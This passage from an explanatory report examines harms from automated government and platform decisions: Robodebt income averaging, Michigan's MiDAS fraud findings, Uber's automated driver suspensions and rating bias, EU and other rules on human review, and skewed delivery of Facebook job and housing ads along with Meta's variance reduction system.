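The District Court gave a still higher number, 67,740 individuals, based on a spreadsheet from the state. But the 62,784 cases without an appeal and the 4,955 with one add up to 67,739, so the spreadsheet probably listed cases rather than individuals, and some people had more than one.

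### Averaging a year's income in Australia

Robodebt used the same calculation in a different benefit system. The Federal Court of Australia described the process in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, its 2026 judgment approving a settlement. The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported at the time. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. The government raised a debt against anyone who did not provide enough information, and could recover it from future benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

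Suppose someone receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights while they have no earnings. They then find a job, stop claiming and earn $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. This person owes nothing, because they earned nothing while claiming. But their income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, and on that income the benefit would be lower by:

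0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 450

Averaging therefore reduces their calculated entitlement to $50 a fortnight and creates a false debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, or 90% of what they received.

Two other people have the same yearly income. One earns a steady $1,000 a fortnight, reports it honestly and receives $50 in benefits each fortnight. The other earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights, hides the income and draws the full benefit, then neither works nor claims for the rest of the year. Someone earning $2,000 a fortnight is entitled to no benefit, so the second person owes the full $6,500 received.

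| | Average income per fortnight | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, irregular earnings | $1,000 | $0 | $5,850 |
| Honest, steady earnings | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Dishonest, irregular earnings | $1,000 | $6,500 | $5,850 |

The honest person with irregular earnings gets the same bill as the dishonest one because they have the same yearly income and received the same amount in benefits. Even a more sophisticated model could not tell them apart using only those two totals. It would need data on when each of them worked.

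According to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, as quoted by the Federal Court, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income, so averaging might conflict with it. A policy adviser's note added that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal prepared for cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

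Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Bias or error?

The false debts were systematic errors. Averaging overstates income in periods when people earn less than usual and understates it when they earn more. People mostly claim benefits when they are earning less, so the mistakes tend to go against them. The calculation was biased relative to the legal standard, which was actual fortnightly income. It also treated groups unequally, because it could give large false debts to people with irregular earnings while leaving people with steady earnings unaffected.

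A formula applied to everyone can still be wrong in a consistent direction for some people. Danks and London's classification treats averaging as a form of processing bias, though this arguably stretches the word "bias" because the government used one formula for everyone, with no model that had learned a prejudice from past data and no protected trait such as race or sex. Smoothing a village's default rate at least makes up for scarce records. A welfare agency gains no such advantage from averaging wages, because payslips can show what a person actually earned each fortnight.

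Unlike Robodebt's arithmetic, MiDAS also treated a missing reply as evidence of intent to defraud, which resembles what Danks and London call interpretation bias. This disadvantaged people who had moved house or no longer checked an old account, even if their wages were steady.

Irregular work might also be more common in some racial, age or other protected groups, in which case averaging would harm those groups more. Michigan's published reversal rates don't show whether this happened, because they are broken down by how the agency decided each case, not by claimants' demographic group.

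Conversely, some people in Australia did owe the money that the government had used an unlawful method to claim. The settlement covers some people whose debts, once officials recalculated them without averaging, were at least as large as the sums the government had recovered.

### What the American courts decided

The Michigan plaintiffs argued that the state had denied them equal protection of the law and due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard before losing property. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim proceed but held that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged an equal protection violation. The court was ruling on the complaint alone and had to assume that the allegations were true, including the 93% error rate. According to a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern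 District of Michigan, the parties then agreed to drop the equal protection claim against all defendants. The courts therefore never tested whether MiDAS treated some groups of claimants worse than others. A due process claim does not require comparing groups, so it is easier to bring for someone who knows only what happened in their own case.

In December 2020 the District Court found strong evidence that the procedures built into MiDAS did not provide basic due process. It said that averaging earnings might be acceptable for investigating an overpayment, but that a fraud finding based only on a conflict with averaged earnings was "neither fair nor impartial". But it refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused. Some people had never received a notice, others had received a confusing one, and only some had their wages averaged, so no single answer could resolve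 all the claims.

The June 2023 appeal concerned only four plaintiffs and two of the agency's supervisors. The Sixth Circuit voted two to one to give the supervisors qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The majority reasoned that none of the four plaintiffs had lost benefits they were already receiving. The state had taken their refunds or wages, or denied them new benefits, months or years after the findings, and they could have appealed in the meantime. The majority found that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful, and it did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional. Claims against CSG and the company that built the software, FAST Enterprises, were still pending.

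The majority still criticized MiDAS, writing that it made no sense to let a computer program make fraud findings that require an assessment of intent, or to average income. But the majority would have decided the appeal the same way if employees had run the whole process. Batchelder thought the injury occurred when the agency issued the finding, and that a right to appeal afterwards could not make up for the lack of a proper hearing beforehand. Appeals may also have been of limited use in practice. She cited an audit that found the agency had failed to answer more than 90% of calls to the number on its notices. At appeal hearings, claimants had no access to the information behind the finding.

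### How the schemes came to an end

MiDAS made automated fraud findings for about 22 months. Claimants sued state officials in April 2015 in *Zynda v. Arwood*, and in July the Auditor General criticised the agency's handling of returned mail. In an interview with Michigan Public (2015) that August, Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers, warned that the system was catching many innocent people. The agency switched off the automated findings the same month. According to Batchelder, the agency said it did so because of the discovery of false findings, not because of a new federal investigation.

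Correcting the old findings took longer. The agency first reviewed only some of them. In January 2017, after pressure from Congressman Sander Levin, it announced in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that it would also review cases in which staff had taken part. It settled the *Zynda* case the next month and finished the review in August 2017, two years after the automated findings had stopped. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

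Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the government kept using averaging for other people. The first class action began on 19 November 2019. The government set up a Royal Commission in August 2022, which reported in July 2023. The inquiry made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled the class action in 2021. These documents supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

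### Compensation

Michigan had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people by early 2019, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). A separate class action, *Bauserman v. State of Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, led to a $20 million settlement that received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that only people who had been forced to pay or had lost tax refunds without a chance to defend themselves could claim a share. The claimants' law firm, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, said there were more than 3,000 claimants, so the average share was below $6,700. One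 of the firm's lawyers told Bridge Michigan that every claimant would recover more than they had lost.

The Australian government agreed in November 2020 to repay the A$751 million it had collected, according to a timeline in The Conversation. It also paid about A$112 million to members of the class action in 2022. Two members sought to reopen that settlement after the Royal Commission's report, and the parties agreed on a new one in September 2025. The new settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, provides up to A$475 million in further compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 people had registered and that Robodebt had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

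People whose money the government took can accept a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who repaid nothing, or whose recalculated debts were at least as large as the amounts recovered, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, through which they may receive up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The Federal Court noted many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after someone close to them died. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for the fixed payments. The individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

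## Uber's automatic blocking of drivers and the legal right to a human decision

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber 824,990,000 euros because the company's software had blocked drivers' accounts without any human involvement. A blocked driver cannot earn money through Uber. As in the MiDAS litigation, the ruling concerned procedure. The authority found that the automation was unlawful but did not find that it discriminated against any group of drivers. Research on customer ratings gives some reason to suspect that this kind of blocking can also be biased, but there is little evidence about Uber's own ratings.

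### What the Dutch authority found

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to CNIL, the French privacy regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The complaint also covered the information Uber gave drivers and its transfers of their data outside the EU, according to CNIL's announcement of the fine, *Automated decisions* (2026). Those two matters had already led to Dutch fines of 10 million euros in 2023 and 290 million in 2024. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

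According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the complaint came from 171 drivers and the case concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them. It temporarily blocked drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low ratings, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. "There was no human assessment here," the Dutch authority wrote in a statement quoted in Paganini's *When the Algorithm Fires You* (2026). The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

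Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the behavior the software treated as fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Like MiDAS's fraud findings, these are conclusions about intent drawn from indirect evidence. A closed road or a passenger's request could also explain a detour.

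Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said that the authority had examined policies "discontinued years ago" and that drivers now have human reviews and a way to appeal. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

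Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers one year of a five-year period and excludes temporary blocks. When the fine became public, the authority had not published the total number of drivers affected, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

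PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board noted in October 2026 that there was no final court decision, so the amount could well change. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in fines announced under the same law. The fine does not compensate the drivers, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

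### How bias enters through ratings

A rule that blocks everyone whose average rating falls below a certain number treats all drivers alike. The platform uses customers' star ratings as a stand-in for how well someone works, but customers may rate equally good service differently. The closest of Danks and London's categories is training data bias, although a simple cut-off involves no training.

The best evidence comes from a 2025 *Nature* study by Botelho, Jun, Humes and DeCelles of a platform that matches customers with home maintenance workers. It covered 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings from the United States and Canada, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*, an article from Jun's university. White workers had an average rating of 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour*, from DeCelles's university, reports that white workers got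 the top rating 86.9% of the time and non-white workers 83.4%.

The platform used a worker's average rating to set their share of the revenue from later jobs. As a result, non-white workers earned an estimated 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned. The calculation could produce this gap without using race.

The researchers' explanation is that a five-star scale leaves room for small deductions. About 85% of ratings were five stars, so a customer might have thought four was a good rating without realizing that it lowered the worker's average. Some customers probably deducted more than one star, because if 3.5% of ratings had dropped from five stars to four, the average would have fallen by only 0.035, half the observed gap.

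The platform then changed its rating system without announcing it. Customers now gave only a thumbs up or thumbs down to show whether they would use the worker again. After the change, both groups got the top rating about 95% of the time, according to the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five-star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism*. Among workers who joined after the switch, there was no racial gap in earnings for the same job. These workers provide the clearest comparison because five-star ratings had never affected their pay.

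The change in the gap alone does not prove that customers had been biased, because a two-point scale would also hide a small real difference in quality. Slightly imperfect work still gets a thumbs up. The researchers therefore ran online experiments in which people rated identical work by white or non-white workers. The racial gap was again larger on the five-star scale. Springer Nature Communities' *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' own account, attributes this to participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality. These participants rated non-white workers more favourably, even with five stars, when told to consider only whether the work was good or bad.

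Together, the field data and the experiments are good evidence that customers' bias caused at least part of the gap. But the field data come from one platform, and the study covered only male workers. A customer who has watched someone repair a pipe may also judge differently from a passenger after a ten-minute ride.

### What a cut-off does to a small gap

On the home-services platform, a low rating reduced a worker's pay. A gap of 0.07 stars can have a much larger effect when a platform removes workers below a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 4.60 and workers' average ratings in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, centred on the study's group averages of 4.79 and 4.72.

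The cut-off is 0.19 stars, or 1.9 standard deviations, below the white workers' average, but only 1.2 standard deviations below the non-white workers' average. If ratings in each group follow a bell curve, about 2.9% of white workers and 11.5% of non-white workers fall below the cut-off. With 1,000 workers in each group, the platform will remove about 29 white workers and 115 non-white workers.

The large difference arises because a bell curve thins out quickly away from its centre. Most workers in both groups have averages well above 4.60, and a shift of 0.07 doesn't affect them. But it moves many of those who were just above the cut-off to just below it. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

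| Assumed cut-off | Assumed spread | White workers removed | Non-white workers removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.60 | 0.10 | 2.9% | 11.5% | 4.0 |
| 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 7.5 |
| 4.70 | 0.10 | 18.4% | 42.1% | 2.3 |
| 4.60 | 0.20 | 17.1% | 27.4% | 1.6 |

A more lenient cut-off harms fewer people but increases the ratio of non-white to white removal rates. At 4.60, the platform removes 86 more non-white workers than white workers per thousand. At 4.50, it removes only 12 more, but the ratio nearly doubles. If a platform reported only the ratio, its more lenient policy would look more discriminatory.

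If both groups work equally well and the whole gap comes from customers' bias, about 86 of the 115 non-white workers in the first row lose their accounts because of that bias, even though the software calculated their averages correctly.

Collecting more ratings would reduce random error but not the effect of customers' bias. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 stars, the random error in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.10 stars with 50 ratings and about 0.03 with 500. A gap of 0.07 stars caused by bias would remain in both averages.

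Changing the rating scale might help, but the study measured its effect on ratings and pay, not on removals. DeCelles also suggests that platforms regularly check ratings for patterns that may reflect bias, and collect more detailed feedback separately so that it does not affect pay.

### What is known about Uber's own ratings

Thomas Liu, an Asian American driver in San Diego, lost his Uber account because his average rating had fallen below 4.6. He sued on behalf of non-white drivers, arguing that Uber's use of star ratings disproportionately harmed them. He pointed out in his complaint that Uber had once refused to allow tipping through its app, citing concerns that passengers' bias would affect tips.

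The trial judge wrote that it was "hardly fanciful to suspect" that the practice hurt minority drivers, but dismissed the case because Liu had not adequately alleged that Uber removed them more often than white drivers. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, supported Liu's appeal in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2023), which describes the ruling.

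Liu's lawyer had tried to supply that evidence with a survey. Law Commentary's *Fired Uber Driver’s Claim of Racial Discrimination Based on Survey Results Fails* reports that it went to 20,000 Uber drivers, all of them the lawyer's clients. The brief gives the number surveyed as 4,093, presumably the number who replied. Among respondents, 24.6% of Asian, 24.1% of Black, 17.4% of white and 16.9% of Latino drivers said that Uber had deactivated them over star ratings.

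An economist the lawyer consulted put the probability of such results at 1 in 10,000 if race had played no role. That calculation doesn't account for who answered the survey. If deactivated Black and Asian drivers were more likely than deactivated white drivers to hire this lawyer or to reply, the survey would show a disparity even if Uber deactivated every group at the same rate. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in June 2024, as Eslinger (2024) reported in *9th Circ. Won't Revive Ex-Uber Driver's Bias Suit*.

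The EEOC had argued that the trial judge asked for too much too early. Companies hold the statistics that could prove a disparity, and plaintiffs normally get access to them only after their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. The agency argued that plaintiffs without them should be able to rely on what is already known, such as research on passengers' bias. Because the case ended at this stage, it did not reveal Uber's average ratings by race, the spread of those ratings or the rate of removal in each group. The published summaries of the Dutch decision do not include these figures either. The calculation with a cut-off of 4.60 therefore shows how a platform could turn a small bias into a large disparity, but not that Uber did.

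Identity checks are another possible source of bias. Uber Eats asks couriers to take selfies, which software compares with their profile photos. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, lost access to the app in 2021 after the company told him his selfies did not match. He brought a race discrimination claim with support from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and a drivers' union. Uber Eats settled the case in 2024, so the tribunal never decided whether the software worked less well on Black faces. Uber denied that automated face verification was why he lost access and said its checks included human review.

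### The right to a human decision in EU law

The Dutch authority did not need any evidence about groups. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts certain automated decisions whether or not they are biased or wrong. It applies if three conditions hold:

- There is a decision about an individual.
- The decision is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's reliability or performance at work).
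- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR limits a company's freedom to let software remove drivers by itself but, as PPC Land points out, does not stop the company from scoring or removing them.

A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. European regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly, so a company that could reasonably use a less intrusive method cannot rely on the contract exception. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health.

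Companies have disputed that they made a decision at all. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks decided. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in December 2023, holding that producing a score is an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time. Without this ruling, the bank could have said that it did not know how the score was calculated, and the agency, which did know, could have said that it had decided nothing. The Austrian woman whose phone company applied a cut-off to her credit score was in much the same position as the loan applicant.

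A second dispute is over when a decision is "solely" automated. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of four drivers whom Uber had permanently removed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued in its defence that software with dozens of rules first detected possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber also said its internal protocols required the team to consider other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information.

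The court accepted this defence for only one driver. Uber had interviewed him before removing him, which made it plausible that a person had really taken part in the decision. For the other three, Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. According to Fountain Court Chambers, the court overturned a lower court's decision on this point and found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no example of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make it permanent.

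The judgment suggests that a company has to show what its reviewers did, not just that it employed them. An interview doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing to change the result, but it lets the driver mention something the software missed, such as a closed road. In draft guidance published in March 2025, the Dutch authority likewise asked for reviewers who have genuine authority to overrule the software and use it when warranted. The decisions covered by the 2026 fine were a simpler case because the authority found that no person had taken part in them.

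The GDPR also gives people a right to know how an automated decision was made. In the Austrian woman's case, C-203/22, the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Giving the person a complex formula does not meet this requirement, but telling them how different data would have changed the result may. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

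These rights are better suited to fraud suspicions than to low ratings. A driver accused of taking a needless detour can explain it to a reviewer. A driver with an average rating of 4.58 can learn that the cut-off is 4.60, and a reviewer can confirm both numbers, but one driver's file will not show whether customers give higher ratings to equally good drivers of another race. The right to a human decision may therefore correct individual errors while leaving a biased rating system in place, even if the reviewers are conscientious.

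### Looser rules elsewhere, and changes in the EU

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it with looser rules that took effect in February 2026. British organisations may now automate significant decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. Since the remaining safeguards apply only after the decision, a platform could probably let software block a driver for low ratings and have a person review the case later, by which time the driver might have lost several days' income.

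Britain still applies the older, stricter restrictions to decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. They would probably cover an automatic block after a failed face check. They would not cover a block based on star ratings, even if the ratings reflect customers' racial bias, because the platform does not need to use any information about race.

From 1 January 2027, new privacy regulations in California will require larger businesses to give notice before they use automated technology to make significant decisions about people. The regulations cover decisions about work, including the suspension and termination of independent contractors. People will be able to ask how the technology was used and, in many cases, to opt out of it. But a business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn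 the decision.

California's test for human involvement resembles the Dutch one. The rules do not cover a decision if the person making it knows how to interpret the software's output, examines that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Approving the output without examining it would not be enough. But under the appeal option, a Californian platform, like a British one, could still block a driver first and involve a person later.

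The EU may also loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal clarifies that a company may decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision. This would make the contract exception much easier to use, and PPC Land thinks the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text. The proposal had not become law when the Dutch authority announced its fine in August 2026.

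Platform workers in the EU should keep a right to a human decision even if Article 22 changes. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, including when the worker is self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated systems affect workers, including their equal treatment. These evaluations could compare ratings and removals across groups, which a reviewer cannot do with only one driver's file.

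## Job and housing adverts that reach unequal audiences

On large advertising platforms, software chooses who sees each advert, and no person reviews those choices. The audience can end up mostly of one sex or race, even if the employer wanted to reach everyone. Unlike a driver whom Uber blocks, a woman whom Facebook never shows an advert for a mechanic's job doesn't know what she has missed, and the employer who paid for the advert may not know either.

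### How an auction chooses an audience

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) divides online advertising into two stages. In the first, the advertiser supplies text and an image, sets a budget and describes the audience, meaning the people who may see the advert. In the second, called delivery, the platform's software fills each space on a person's screen by holding an auction among the adverts whose audience includes that person. The winning advert appears almost immediately.

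The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which Facebook's owner, Meta, ranks adverts:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Advertisers usually set a budget rather than choose individual bids. Meta's software then bids on their behalf, without reporting how much it bid for each user.

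Unequal delivery can begin with the software's prediction of who will click. Suppose a forestry company offers $1 per click, and the software expects 2% of men and 1.5% of women to click. Leaving quality scores aside, showing the advert is worth 2 cents for a man and 1.5 cents for a woman. If the best rival advert is worth 1.8 cents for everyone, the forestry company wins every auction for a man and none for a woman, so no women see the advert even though the software expected them to click three-quarters as often as men. In practice, rivals' offers vary from one auction to the next, so the effect is usually less extreme.

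Cost can also make delivery unequal, even if the software predicts the same response from everyone. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,200 women in an employer's audience are online today, and the platform can show each of them one advert. The highest rival bid is 1 cent for 600 of the men and 300 of the women, and 2 cents for everyone else, perhaps because shops compete harder for women's attention. The employer has to match the rival bid to win, and the software buys the cheapest views first.

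| Budget | Men reached | Women reached | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| $22 | 800 | 750 | 52% |
| $35 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 45% |

An employer can buy all the one-cent views for $9, and two-thirds of those views are by men. Reaching everyone costs $35. An employer with a small budget therefore gets a mostly male audience without asking for one.

Lambrecht and Tucker proposed an explanation of this kind in their 2019 study of adverts promoting careers in science and technology. Ali and colleagues recount that the adverts consistently reached more men than women, although Facebook had more female users and women were more likely to click. Predicted response alone should therefore have favoured women. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that women were more expensive to reach because their higher click rates made them more valuable to advertisers in general.

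Ali and colleagues ran the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it at very low budgets and less than 45% at high budgets. The pattern held for an audience of all American users and for random lists of phone numbers.

### Experiments on Facebook

The same researchers then kept the budget and target audience fixed and changed the advert. They ran the adverts in each comparison at the same time so that they faced the same competition from other advertisers. An advert about bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% men, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was more than 90% women. Most of the difference came from the image. When the researchers swapped the two images partway through a run, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

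Facebook's software might still have been reacting to users in some way the researchers couldn't see, so they made stereotypically masculine and feminine images almost completely transparent. People would see only a white square. Among all American users, the audience for adverts with invisible masculine images was still about 58% men, compared with about 44% for those with feminine images. People could not have responded to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have classified the images and steered the adverts accordingly. What it had learned from users' past behaviour may well have influenced this steering.

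Ali and colleagues next advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different images, targeting the same audience each time. The adverts for lumber work reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience reached was 85% female for supermarket cashier adverts and 75% Black for taxi driver adverts.

Facebook does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their adverts, so the researchers had to infer it. They uploaded lists of voters from North Carolina, where voter records include race, and took the white voters from one set of regions and the Black voters from another. They then used Facebook's breakdown of views by region to estimate the breakdown by race. About 10% of views fell outside the chosen regions, so they had to leave these out.

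Because local tastes might affect the results for housing adverts, the researchers ran each advert a second time with the regions swapped. Adverts for cheap houses to buy reached an audience that was about 51% Black, while those for luxury rentals reached one that was about 73% Black. A neutral advert that linked to Google reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black, possibly because more of the Black voters on the lists had Facebook accounts or were online at the time. The adverts are therefore best compared with each other, and the ones for cheap houses reached an unusually large share of white users.

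The experiments show that Facebook's delivery could produce large gaps by itself, but not how large the gap is for a typical employer or landlord, because the adverts were the researchers' own.

### The defence that users' interests differ

Not every unequal audience is a problem. In the same study, an advert for a list of country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, and one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white. If musical tastes differ that much, this unequal delivery mostly spares people adverts they don't want. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, says in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that platforms defend their delivery of job adverts similarly, by pointing out that advertisers want to reach the people most likely to click.

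This defence can't explain inequality caused by advertising costs. In Lambrecht and Tucker's study, women clicked on the adverts more often than men but saw fewer of them.

When software's predictions cause a job advert to reach unequal audiences, an employer could argue that fewer women than men have the qualifications for some jobs, which may also be a defence in court. Comparing adverts for lumberjacks and nurses can't test this argument, because the two jobs require different skills. A better test is to advertise two jobs that require the same skills, one at a company that employs mostly men and the other at a company that employs mostly women. If the two adverts reach different proportions of men and women, qualifications can't be the reason.

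Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, controlled for qualifications on Facebook and LinkedIn. They found a skew by sex on Facebook that differences in qualifications could not justify, but no such skew on LinkedIn. The Facebook result doesn't rule out a difference in interests, since two people with the same qualifications may want to work for different companies. The LinkedIn result suggests that a platform can deliver job adverts without this skew, although LinkedIn's users, many of whom are there to look for work, may behave differently from Facebook's.

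Even an accurate prediction about a group can be wrong about one of its members. A woman who wants to work in forestry may never see the advert because the software predicts that people like her will ignore it. Ali and colleagues compare this with older media, where someone curious about adverts aimed at other people could buy a different newspaper. A Facebook user can delete some of the interests the platform has attributed to her, but she can't see or correct a prediction that she is *not* interested in something.

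Clicks may also be the wrong target. An employer wants good applicants, and as Bannor points out, fitting a profile does not make someone qualified for the job. Clicks depend partly on who was shown the adverts before. If women rarely see adverts for forestry work, they will rarely click on them, and software that learns from clicks will get little evidence that any women are interested.

### Meta's variance reduction system

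The first attempts at a remedy restricted how advertisers could target their adverts. In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or ZIP code. Ali and colleagues warned that this would not affect bias in delivery and might even give it more influence, because a broader audience gives the software more people to choose from.

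The US Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022, alleging that the algorithms that choose who receives housing adverts relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex. According to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, a court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System. It later voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit.

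VRS compares two sets of shares. One is each group's share of the views an advert has received so far. The other is the group's share of all the advert views that the eligible audience received on Meta's platforms over the previous 30 days. Because this baseline counts views and not people, heavy users have more weight in it. The gap between the two, added up over the groups and halved, is what the settlement calls variance:

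variance = ½ × sum over groups of |baseline share − actual share|

Variance here is roughly the fraction of views that would have to move from one group to another to match the baseline, not the statistical variance of an estimate. If men and women each account for half of the baseline but men receive only 40% of an advert's views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%.

When the gap is too large, VRS changes the bids. In the forestry example, it could raise the bid for women from $1 to $1.25 a click. If 1.5% of women click, showing the advert to a woman would then be worth 1.875 cents, which beats the rival's 1.8 cents. But if the company pays 1.8 cents a view, each click from a woman will cost $1.20, compared with 90 cents for a man.

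Meta gives the part of VRS that makes these adjustments a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the gap, but not the user's sex or race. The summary must contain some information related to sex and race, or VRS could not determine which bids to raise. The system therefore uses proxies to reduce a disparity that other proxies may have caused. Meta measures the gap using the sex that users report and an estimate of their race based on their surname and zip code.

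The settlement requires 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views to have a variance of no more than 10% by sex, and 81% to have a variance of no more than 10% by race. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives 27 June 2026 as the end of court oversight.

### What outside checks found

A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checks Meta's compliance. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (July 2023) reported that the reviewer had verified that VRS met the agreed standards. This evidence is limited because, as Imana and colleagues explain, the reviewer recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies. It places no adverts of its own and sees no data on costs, so it can catch a mistake in Meta's arithmetic more easily than one in the underlying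 counts.

Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of adverts, each consisting of two copies of the same advert with a budget of $20 for a day. They labelled one copy as a housing advert, which switches VRS on. None of the adverts was about housing, because Meta might have rejected an unlabelled housing advert. The subjects included golf, university courses and a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women.

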